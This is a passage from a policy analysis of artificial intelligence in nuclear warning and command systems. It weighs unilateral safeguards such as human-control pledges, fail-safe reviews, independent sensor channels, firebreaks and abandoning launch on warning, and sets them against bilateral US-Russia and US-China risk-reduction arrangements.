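| Chance of being kept, once adopted | 90% | 80% |
| Expected reduction in risk | 10.8% | 1.7% |

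If states adopted and kept both measures, the treaty would be almost three times as effective as the review. But the review has more than six times the treaty's expected effect, because states are much more likely to adopt and keep it.

The treaty would have a larger expected effect than the review if its chance of adoption rose above about 32 per cent. A treaty that was certain to be adopted would have an expected effect of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 33.6 per cent, and dividing the review's 10.8 per cent by this gives about 0.32.

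The criteria have equal weight in this multiplication, so halving the chance of adoption lowers the result as much as halving the share of the risk. Feasibility decides the result because it differs much more between the two measures. The treaty acts on twice as much of the risk as the review, but it is one-sixteenth as likely to be adopted. That is a good reason to put feasibility first, as Boulanin and colleagues do. Lin (2025) reaches a similar judgement without numbers. He thinks that international limits on AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely, because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, but that states can reduce the risks from their own use of AI.

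The comparison should also include the burden each measure places on a state. A state bears the burden of a review as soon as it carries one out, but it gives up the military capability that a treaty forbids only if the treaty takes effect. A fair comparison weighs each measure's expected reduction in risk against its expected burden, and by that standard a treaty with a 5 per cent chance of taking effect isn't very burdensome to pursue. Negotiating a treaty that will probably fail can therefore be sensible, provided that it doesn't delay the review.

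Estimates of this kind exist for nuclear risk as a whole. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that failsafe reviews by all the nuclear-armed states, meant to find and fix causes of accidental or inadvertent use, would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent and had a 15 per cent chance of happening. The figures for the crisis communications network were 25 and 15 per cent. Multiplying each reduction by its probability gives an expected reduction of 3 per cent for the reviews and just under 4 per cent for the network. The superforecasters were more pessimistic, and their medians imply 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. These products are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

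The experts' 15 per cent is compatible with the invented 80 per cent for a one-state review. If nine states each had an 80 per cent chance of adopting a review, and each decided independently, the chance that all nine would do so is about 13 per cent. Real governments watch one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The median expert thought that spending $500 million on getting the reviews adopted would double their chance of adoption to 30 per cent, so feasibility should not be treated as fixed.

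The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Using one estimate instead of the other changes the expected benefit of every measure by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it greatly affects how much a government should be willing to pay for any of them.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The inputs are guesses, and the people best placed to make them disagree widely. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in numerical estimates of escalation, and traced it mainly to disagreement about how escalation works. In the invented example, the review would stay ahead of the treaty despite a large mistake in any one input. It would fall behind only if it cut its share of the risk by less than 8 per cent, instead of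 50. But mistakes in several inputs multiply, and someone who likes safety reviews could easily overrate all four. If each were half as large, the review's expected effect would shrink by a factor of sixteen, to 0.7 per cent, which is less than the treaty's.

The probability that a measure will be adopted also means little without a time frame. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance of adoption within three years might have a much higher chance within twenty, but it would not reduce the risk until it was adopted.

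One also cannot simply add up the results for several measures, because their effects can overlap. Suppose that states adopt and keep both the review and the treaty, and that the treaty covers everything the review does. The treaty removes 42 per cent of the risk and cuts the part that the review addresses from 30 per cent of the original risk to 9 per cent. The review then halves that remainder, removing another 4.5 percentage points instead of the 15 it would have removed alone. Measures can also strengthen each other. For example, a hotline is more useful if the officers at both ends know what their own software can get wrong.

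Adopting a cheap measure can make a stronger one more or less likely. A government that has finished a review may tell its critics that the problem is solved, which could make a treaty less likely. With the treaty's chance at 5 per cent, this hardly matters, because losing that chance entirely would forfeit only 1.7 points of expected reduction. If the chance were 40 per cent, the loss would exceed 13 points, which is more than the review delivers. The review could also make the treaty more likely by giving the state tested procedures to offer its rivals later. Raising the treaty's chance from 5 to 15 per cent would add about 3.4 points.

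Boulanin and colleagues recommend a step-by-step approach that combines awareness-raising and transparency with talks on concrete limits, relying on preparation to lead to further progress. Su and colleagues similarly hope that smaller forums will serve as stepping stones. This may be right, but governments can also stop after the early measures they find easy to accept.

The hardest effect to estimate is that a safeguard may encourage riskier use. If the review halves the danger from each AI system but reassures the military so much that it installs twice as many, the total risk is unchanged. Some effect of this kind seems likely. In the exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology describes, participants were wary of many of the AI systems, yet they were willing to leave them on during a crisis and use the crisis to measure their accuracy. They would probably have been less cautious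 if the systems had been certified as safe. An estimate of how much the review reduces risk therefore has to account for what the military does afterwards.

### Why write the guesses down

The numbers are still useful, because a government that prefers a review to a treaty has already judged how much each would achieve and how likely each is to happen. If it keeps those judgements vague, nobody can tell which of them to dispute.

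Vague descriptions of probability have caused trouble before. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. They also cite a survey in which readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. An official who called a treaty "a real possibility" could therefore mean a probability above or below 32 per cent, the point at which the treaty starts to rank above the review.

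Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people treat numbers as more certain than they are. The decimal place in 10.8 per cent means nothing outside the example. The break-even point is more useful than the totals because it shows which disagreements would change the ranking. Someone who thinks the treaty has a 10 per cent chance rather than 5 should still put the review first, unless they also dispute one of the other inputs. Kwong and colleagues similarly argue that forecasting helps to identify the sources of disagreement. Two analysts who rank the measures differently may find that they agree about how much a treaty would achieve and disagree only about whether Moscow and Beijing would sign it. More research on the reliability of AI would not resolve that disagreement.

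## What one state can do alone

A government can make its own nuclear systems safer without any other country's agreement. It can promise to keep humans in control, pay outsiders to look for faults, build safeguards into the equipment, or change its war plans to give leaders more time to think. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* defines risk reduction to include both unilateral steps like these and cooperative ones. Promising to keep humans in control is the easiest of these steps, and most nuclear-armed states have done so.

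### What governments have promised

The best-known pledge is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This covers the people who tell the president what is happening and the crews who carry out the order, as well as the president's own decision. The sentence doesn't mention AI, and it appears in a passage about accidental and unauthorised launch, alongside procedures, technical safeguards and redundant sensors.

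Britain published a similar promise in June 2022, four months before the US posture review came out, although ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes the American sentence as a first among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. In August 2022, France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to that year's NPT review conference with nearly the same wording as the American sentence. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects these texts and the later ones, which differ more than the common phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

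| State and text | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Who is in charge, whatever AI the systems use |
| France, Britain and the United States, joint paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" for all critical actions | Informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
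| United States, posture review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems, with no explicit mention of nuclear decisions |
| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
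| United States, Pentagon statement, February 2026 | "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | The nuclear field in general |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing, without the words "all actions critical" |
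| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, as a principle for nuclear-weapon states to endorse |

The American wording changed twice in 2026. A senior defence official made the Pentagon's statement during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes it, along with the official's assurance that no policy under consideration would let AI make the decision. The statement covers only the decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that inform or execute it. The official was answering a newspaper and may not have meant to narrow anything. But a few days later Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee that he didn't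 plan a new posture review because the first Trump administration's had been very good, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports. That review, from 2018, didn't mention AI directly. It was unclear whether the 2022 sentence still stood until the American report to the NPT conference brought back most of it.

The commentary *Messages from Moscow* calls Russia's promise encouraging and notes that Russia had apparently not made such a statement before. But the promise is vague, since a human can play "a decisive role" in a process that software mostly runs. The commander of Russia's missile forces was more specific in December 2024. Su and colleagues quote him as calling it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because his force hadn't yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine work. That is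 a sensible reason, but it would no longer apply if the technology improved. China's leader has gone further than its white paper by agreeing with Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A pledge that covers only the launch decision blocks none of the five routes, because none of them requires a machine to give the order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch. If so, the narrow pledges only commit governments to what they would do anyway. Governments give up very little by making these pledges and can easily drop them. A pledge that also covers informing the president could address routes 1 (false warning) and 2 (hurried reliance on machines), but only if somebody decides what it requires.

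### Three tests of human control

In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a definition of "in the loop" for weapons, under which a human must select the targets and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, which otherwise goes ahead. Neither definition fits the process that turns satellite data into a briefing for the president.

The UN has long debated autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report from that debate, in which states want operators to know enough about the system and the situation, and to be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, and interrupt it or switch it off. These requirements don't bind anyone in nuclear matters, but they make it easier to see what is missing in a particular case.

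Suppose that a president sees only a summary written by software. Because he alone decides, this would satisfy the Pentagon's statement of February 2026 and a pledge like India's. The 2022 wording is stricter. It requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, which surely include writing that summary. The human would presumably be an analyst who has read the underlying reports and can hold the summary back. Presidents have always depended on summaries, and the people who write them also leave things out, but a president can ask them what they omitted, and other people have seen the same reports. If only the software has read the reports, the president can question only the software.

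Suppose an officer has two minutes to object to a warning. What happens if he does nothing matters more than the time limit. If the warning goes up the chain unless he objects, he is on the loop, which falls short of the American pledge. If nothing moves until he approves, he is in the loop, although two minutes may be only enough time to press the button. His superiors can't tell from his record whether he is checking anything, because if the software is right 999 times in 1,000, an officer who approves everything unread will be right just as often. They could find out by slipping false alarms into exercises and counting how many he catches. Requiring his approval also creates a risk that a genuine warning will stall because he is dead or out of contact.

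An automated warning filter discards flashes that it classifies as sunlight or debris before any officer sees them, and people can't look at every one. A strict reading of the 2022 sentence would forbid this, along with the software that has picked missile plumes out of clutter since the 1970s, and the Pentagon can hardly have meant that. Under a workable rule, people would set the filter's threshold, check samples of what it discards and be able to recover the raw data. A filter that only discards signals can't create a false alarm, though it can miss an attack. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing an attack may itself push militaries into wider and faster automation.

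Governments could settle such cases by publishing a list of the functions that must stay in human hands, but no nuclear-armed state has fully done so. They would give up more with a list than with a pledge, because a list would reveal something about how their systems work and rule out tools that a commander might later want. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, told The Washington Post, in the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the question is how far AI will affect the human's decision. A list of functions would at least start to answer that question.

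### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways that a broken part, a human mistake or interference by an intruder could set off a nuclear weapon or lead a president to order an attack. The reviewers should be independent of the people who run the systems. At the end of the Cold War, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, chaired a committee that did this kind of work for the Pentagon.

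Congress ordered a new review in the defence authorisation act for 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's posture review, the new review would cover the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, which together make up the whole chain from sensor to launch. Su and colleagues write that the United States conducted the review in 2022, but in October of that year the Pentagon was still promising to commission it. The posture review therefore gives the new review's remit, which doesn't mention AI, but no findings.

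Su and colleagues want any future review to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. Reviewers can't trace a machine-learning model's errors as they could with rule-based software, so they would have to test the model on unusual inputs, and there have been few nuclear crises from which to draw realistic ones. They would also need to know which systems share a model, supplier or training data, and to repeat their tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

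Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Even a good review is therefore more likely to reveal a faulty part than a bad interaction between parts that each work well.

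Reviews most directly address false warning (route 1) and intrusion into NC3 (route 4). They can also help with automation bias if the reviewers watch people using the software under time pressure, and with hasty adoption if a military has to pass the review before it installs anything. They do not address a rival's fear for its submarines. The main drawbacks are the expense, the demand on scarce specialists' time and the risk of a leak, since a list of faults in a nuclear command system would help an attacker. If the reviews were completely secret, nobody outside could tell whether the government had fixed the faults. A government could publish the number of recommendations and how many it had carried out without describing any of them.

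Britain has taken a weaker step than asking outsiders to examine the system. Its Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords in 2025 that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, according to Su and colleagues.

### Independent warning channels

American practice calls for an attack to show up on independent kinds of sensor, and some simple arithmetic shows how AI could undermine this. The figures are invented. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm once in every 1,000 assessments, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong at the same time once in a million assessments (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose that the military runs both streams of data through one AI program, and that once in 10,000 assessments the program makes both of them show an attack that isn't happening. The chance of a false agreement becomes

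0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 9,900. That is roughly a hundred times higher than before. At 10,000 assessments a year, the two sensors would agree on a false attack about once a century without the program and about once a year with it.

The program in this example is ten times more reliable than either sensor, yet it causes 99 per cent of the false agreements. Better sensors wouldn't help, because signals from even two perfect sensors would still pass through the program. An engineer who monitored each sensor separately would hardly notice a problem, since each sensor's false alarms would rise only from 1 to about 1.1 per 1,000.

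If each sensor had its own program, with the same failure rate but unrelated failures, the chance of a false agreement would fall back to about 1.2 in a million. The danger in the example therefore comes from sharing the AI, and a military can use AI on both channels without much loss of safety if the programs fail independently. That condition is hard to meet, because two models trained on the same data may misread the same cloud.

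Shared computer systems caused problems in nuclear warning before machine learning was used. In the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, a training tape fed a simulated attack into a system that supplied several command centres, so they all saw the same attack. Officers dismissed the alarm after checking directly with the sensors, which they could do because the sensor data still existed separately from what their screens displayed.

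Independent channels mainly act on route 1, but they also help with route 4 because an intruder has to corrupt two systems consistently. They require a second program and a second team, and they give up some of the convenience of a single fused picture. The two channels will sometimes disagree, leaving an officer to make an awkward judgement, as Petrov had to, and it was better that he did. The channels also have to survive a conventional war. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, and a country that loses its radars this way may have only its satellites left.

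### Separation and firebreaks

Separation means keeping AI tools off the equipment that can launch a weapon. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear restraint. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he proposes that early-warning AI stay physically disconnected from launch authority, with no cable or radio link from the warning software to the network that carries launch orders. A person would have to read the warning on one system and enter any order on another, so neither a software fault nor an intruder in the warning system could produce a launch order directly.

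Physical separation doesn't stop bad information, because a person can read it on one side and act on it on the other. Kimball addresses part of this problem by asking governments to keep AI-assisted software out of target selection, both in peacetime plans and in changes made after a nuclear war has started. Otherwise, a leader could be choosing among options that all came from the same program.

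Kimball also wants automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. The electronic locks on American weapons already do something similar at the end of the command chain, and firebreaks would apply the same principle earlier. For example, software might be able to draft an order raising a bomber base's alert level, but the network would not send it until two officers had entered their codes.

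It is hard to decide which actions a firebreak should block. Launching a missile is an obvious case, but jamming a satellite is less clear, because it may look like an ordinary conventional operation to the side that does it and like the start of a nuclear attack to the side that depends on the satellite. A firebreak stops only the actions its designers listed. If it malfunctioned, it could also stop a legitimate order, and an enemy who knew about it might try to make it fail. Planners who need the weapons to work whenever the president orders their use will want evidence that this can't happen.

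A related idea is an off switch. Technology companies' commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul included a way of shutting down models whose risks became intolerable, and Su and colleagues suggest that the nuclear field could use such a mechanism. An off switch is useful only if staff can do the work without the software. Otherwise, a commander who distrusts the system in a crisis will probably leave it on because there is nothing to replace it.

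These safeguards mostly address route 4 and the risk that a machine error in warning leads to a launch. They do less to relieve time pressure, although requiring two people's approval forces at least a short pause. The locks exist, but Kimball presents the firebreaks and the rule on target selection as measures states should adopt. The Pentagon instead plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. Kimball warns that this would make intrusions easier to misread, as in route 4, and that wrongly configured conventional software could cause an accidental nuclear launch. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. Separating the nuclear and conventional systems will presumably get harder as they become more integrated.

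The European Leadership Network is trying to turn such ideas into specific policies through a project called Firebreaks, with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The network's paper *Firebreaks* calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", partly because nuclear operations are so opaque. The partners plan to draw up a list of options with experts on AI and nuclear operations, test it against American conditions in tabletop exercises, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the options would work there. That last step could change the list considerably, because American safeguards are designed for a country with plenty of sensors, hidden submarines and a president who can be reached, and a smaller nuclear power may have none of these.

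### Giving up launch on warning

A false alarm is most dangerous when a government plans to launch on warning, because it has to decide before it can find out whether the alarm was false. A government that waits will find out when no warheads arrive. Giving up reliance on launch on warning therefore acts on route 2 by removing the deadline, and it makes every failure on route 1 less harmful. In the sensor example, a false agreement once a year would be far less dangerous for a state that doesn't plan to fire within minutes of a warning.

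The United States has taken a partial step. In the posture review, the U.S. Department of Defense says that it keeps the ability to launch during an attack but doesn't rely on doing so, that its forces can withstand a first strike, and that leaders would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. A president could still launch early, but shouldn't have to.

Two older practices accompany this policy. American missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean, which limits the harm from an accidental launch but not from a deliberate one, because a crew acting on an order would load real targets first. Each land-based missile also carries only one warhead, so an attacker must use at least one warhead, and probably two, to destroy a single American one. This makes a first strike less attractive.

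A government could go further and remove the launch-on-warning option from its plans and exercises. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. The 2022 posture review kept a sole-purpose declaration as a goal but rejected it for now because some allies are vulnerable to devastating non-nuclear attacks. There has been no sign of change since, and in August 2026 Colby and the head of Strategic Command both emphasised that policy on when nuclear weapons could be used would stay the same (Arms Control Association, 2026).

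Critics of such a change make a serious argument that a public promise to wait until enemy warheads arrive before launching removes one of the enemy's reasons not to strike. Land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations. If an enemy believes that they might be launched before its warheads arrive, an attack on them could achieve nothing except the destruction of its own cities. If it is confident that they will stay put, it might hope to destroy hundreds of them and then threaten the cities of a country with fewer weapons left. Early strikes could also kill the country's leaders or cut their communications.

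How much deterrence a state loses by renouncing launch on warning depends on which of its weapons would survive a first strike. The United States keeps part of its force on submarines, so an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face enough warheads to ruin it. The loss for the United States therefore looks small, and the Pentagon's claim that it doesn't rely on launch on warning supports this. The case for keeping the option is much stronger for a state with few weapons, no submarines at sea or a leadership concentrated in one city. AI-aided tracking could strengthen that case for every state by making submarines less certain to survive.

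In 2022 the Pentagon objected to a different step, de-alerting, which means making missiles physically unable to launch quickly, for instance by storing the warheads separately. In a crisis, each side would have an incentive to put its missiles back on alert, and the other might read this as preparation for an attack or try to strike before the work was finished. That is a good reason to be careful with de-alerting, but not a reason to keep launch on warning in the plans, since a state can keep missiles ready to fire without intending to fire them on a radar warning alone.

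Waiting also costs money, because retaliating after an attack requires communications that survive explosions, command posts that move and someone alive with the authority to give the order. This problem led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Perhaps for this reason, other governments aren't rushing to follow. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly, and India has reportedly been negotiating with Russia for a long-range warning radar. The radar would make launching on warning possible without committing India to it.

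### If rivals can't see the restraint

Sceptics of unilateral measures say that rivals won't respond to measures they can't see. The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no means of verifying whether humans control one another's nuclear weapons. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not the code that blocks an unauthorised order. Sceptics therefore expect a rival to keep planning for the worst, while the state that restricted itself may be slower in a crisis. The Pentagon describes AI as a source of "decision advantage", and generals are reluctant to give up an advantage without getting something in return.

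The sceptics are right about some postures but mostly wrong about safeguards. A second warning channel protects the state that installs it. If a state's software falsely reports an attack and its president responds, the rival's real retaliation will land on that state's own cities. The channel reduces that danger even if the rival never learns that it exists, and it gives the rival nothing to exploit. The same is true of fail-safe reviews and most kinds of separation. Firebreaks are slightly easier to exploit, because an enemy who knew how long an approval took might try to strike within that time. Renouncing launch on warning is the easiest to exploit, so it depends on forces that can survive an attack.

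Some unilateral steps are also easy for other states to observe. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts that China has refused to commit to new agreements on notifying others of missile launches, yet told the United States and other countries in advance about its long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Safeguards inside a command system are harder to show, but Kimball suggests regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. For a rival, an auditor's report would be weaker evidence than a photograph of a silo but stronger than another promise to keep a human in the loop.

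A state acting alone can't fix its rival's software. Suppose two rivals each account for half of the risk that a false alarm starts a war between them. Perfect safeguards in one country would halve the danger to its own people, whatever the other country did. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. That is too strong for the half of the risk that a government can reduce without an agreement, but about right for the half that comes from its rival. Each state therefore has an interest in how well its rival's safeguards work. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states which already cooperate could develop common methods for assessing AI risks, and they cite the electronic locks on nuclear weapons as an earlier case of such cooperation.

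## Agreements between two or three nuclear rivals

A government that makes its own warning and command systems safer is still exposed to faults in its rival's. Rivals can reduce some of that danger by telling each other that a launch is a test or that a strange event was an accident, or by agreeing not to interfere with each other's command networks. Washington and Moscow have had such arrangements since the 1960s. Washington has very few with Beijing, although most of the recent diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has been between those two.

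### Tools from before AI

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a teletype line rather than a telephone, and each side typed in its own language and the other translated. Text is slower than speech, but it gives leaders time to think and is harder to misunderstand. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to a damaged American ship, the Liberty, and not joining the war. A president could use the link today to send Moscow a message about AI without a new agreement.

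The hotline doesn't oblige anyone to send anything, but a less famous agreement from 1971 requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war. These include the detection of unidentified objects by their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Its drafters weren't thinking of AI, but an AI agent inside a warning network fits the wording well. The United States has no equivalent agreement with China.

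American and Soviet crews used to harass each other's ships. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 forbids simulated attacks, sets out signals and requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations, but it doesn't limit any weapons. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review recent incidents. This is probably the part most worth copying for AI, because officers could discuss a malfunction after tempers had cooled.

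In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange formal notifications at any hour. The European Council on Foreign Relations recalls that on 11 September 2001 the Americans used this channel to reassure the Kremlin that their defensive posture wasn't aimed at Russia. Most of the messages are routine, such as the launch notices required by an agreement of May 1988. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

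China and Russia signed a launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. Since 2005 they have also given each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

| Tool | What it does now | What AI would require |
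|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Carries any message between the leaders | A way to show that a message isn't forged |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Sets rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea | Rules for uncrewed vessels and drones |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Exchange set notifications around the clock | A standard form for AI incidents, and staff who know whom to ask about them |
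| US-Soviet launch notification, 1988 | Gives 24 hours' notice of strategic missile launches | A separate notice for large exercises with autonomous systems |
| China-Russia launch notification, 2009 | Gives notice of ballistic missile and space launches | The same |
| India-Pakistan ban on attacking nuclear installations, 1988 | Protects listed sites | Clear wording that cyberattacks count and that command networks are off limits |
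| India-Pakistan missile test notification, 2005 | Gives three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Coverage of cruise missiles and drones |

The India-Pakistan ban would be the hardest to extend. Each government can list its reactors because the other already knows where they are, but a list of command networks would help an attacker find them. The two sides would have to protect such networks as a category, without listing them individually.

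Adapting a risk reduction centre is much easier and has a precedent. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their centres for questions about serious cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. To cover AI incidents, the form would need a few extra lines, such as who runs the system, whether anyone still controls it and when it will stop.

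A newer problem is proving that a message is genuine. Without a way to check, a forged call could do more damage than an unanswered one. In a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, wants Washington and Beijing to promise never to use AI to simulate or manipulate each other's official communications, and to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages.

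### One sentence in Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. They also agreed that their countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly.

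That sentence took years to obtain. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed a promise of this kind in the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon staff found it weird and wondered why anyone would hand such decisions to AI. He thinks it got into the 2022 posture review partly because the Pentagon had more important things to deal with. Washington then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from Beijing. In May 2024 officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. Six months later Xi accepted a version shorter than the American one.

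Each government published its own account of the meeting rather than a joint document, and the two accounts contained the same sentence. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at Biden's National Security Council, counts that as a win in dealings with China but says he "wouldn't call it an agreement."

Like the narrower national pledges, the statement covers only the decision, so either country could let software filter its warning data, assess an attack and draft the options without breaking its word. McGuire would defend the use of AI in early warning. He complains that people misstate the agreement as "no AI in NC3", which he considers profoundly wrong because he thinks AI will greatly improve early warning.

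The leaders also didn't define human control. SIPRI points out that a definition would be difficult because nuclear-armed states authorise nuclear use in different ways, and some reveal more than others about how they do it. The leaders didn't mention cyberattacks on command networks, provide a way to verify compliance, or set a date for further talks. Vaddi says that to put the promise into practice, each side would have to understand how the other is integrating AI into its military, which is a well-kept secret.

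On its own, the statement removes very little risk. It is more useful as evidence of what is feasible. China agreed to it, though it rarely agrees with the United States on any wording about nuclear policy. But the statement took two years even though it required neither side to give anything up, so a promise that restricts real software is likely to take much longer.

Progress afterwards was slow. Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported the following May that no talks had followed. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control and have experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

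Something like a reaffirmation came about six months later, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this from the same interview. In the first, humans are involved in "any military decisions"; in the second, no "major military operation" starts without a person. The first is much broader, since it covers a drone choosing a single target and the second probably does not.

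Nobody can settle which version the leaders meant, because the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's remark about AI in general, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the two countries should ensure it always remains under human control. The Lima sentence has gaps, but both governments put it in writing.

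### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The first round took place in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

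Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their texts side by side, and they match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The passages on the dialogue and the channel do not mention nuclear weapons or armed forces.

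UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date of the November meeting as the 27th. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that, still described the meeting as due that month. Both were published before the meeting, so they show that the governments planned it but can't confirm that it happened. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they would have another chance to push the matter along.

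The choice of negotiators matters as much as the date. UDN names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the heads of the two teams in September, and both men mainly handle economic matters. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent has said that he expects to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. These are sensible subjects, and better testing could prevent some accidents of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026. But a channel between a treasury and a vice premier's office doesn't reach the people who run missile-warning systems.

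The channel's purpose is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who sits at each end and whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists similar open questions about which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A Chinese participant told the account that there had been very little time in September and that the specifics would come in November.

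CISS, which is among those advising on the dialogue, thinks the most promising first subject is misuse by criminals and other non-state groups. This is probably the easiest subject for the governments to agree on, but an agreement on it would do little about the five routes, apart from making some cyber incidents less likely.

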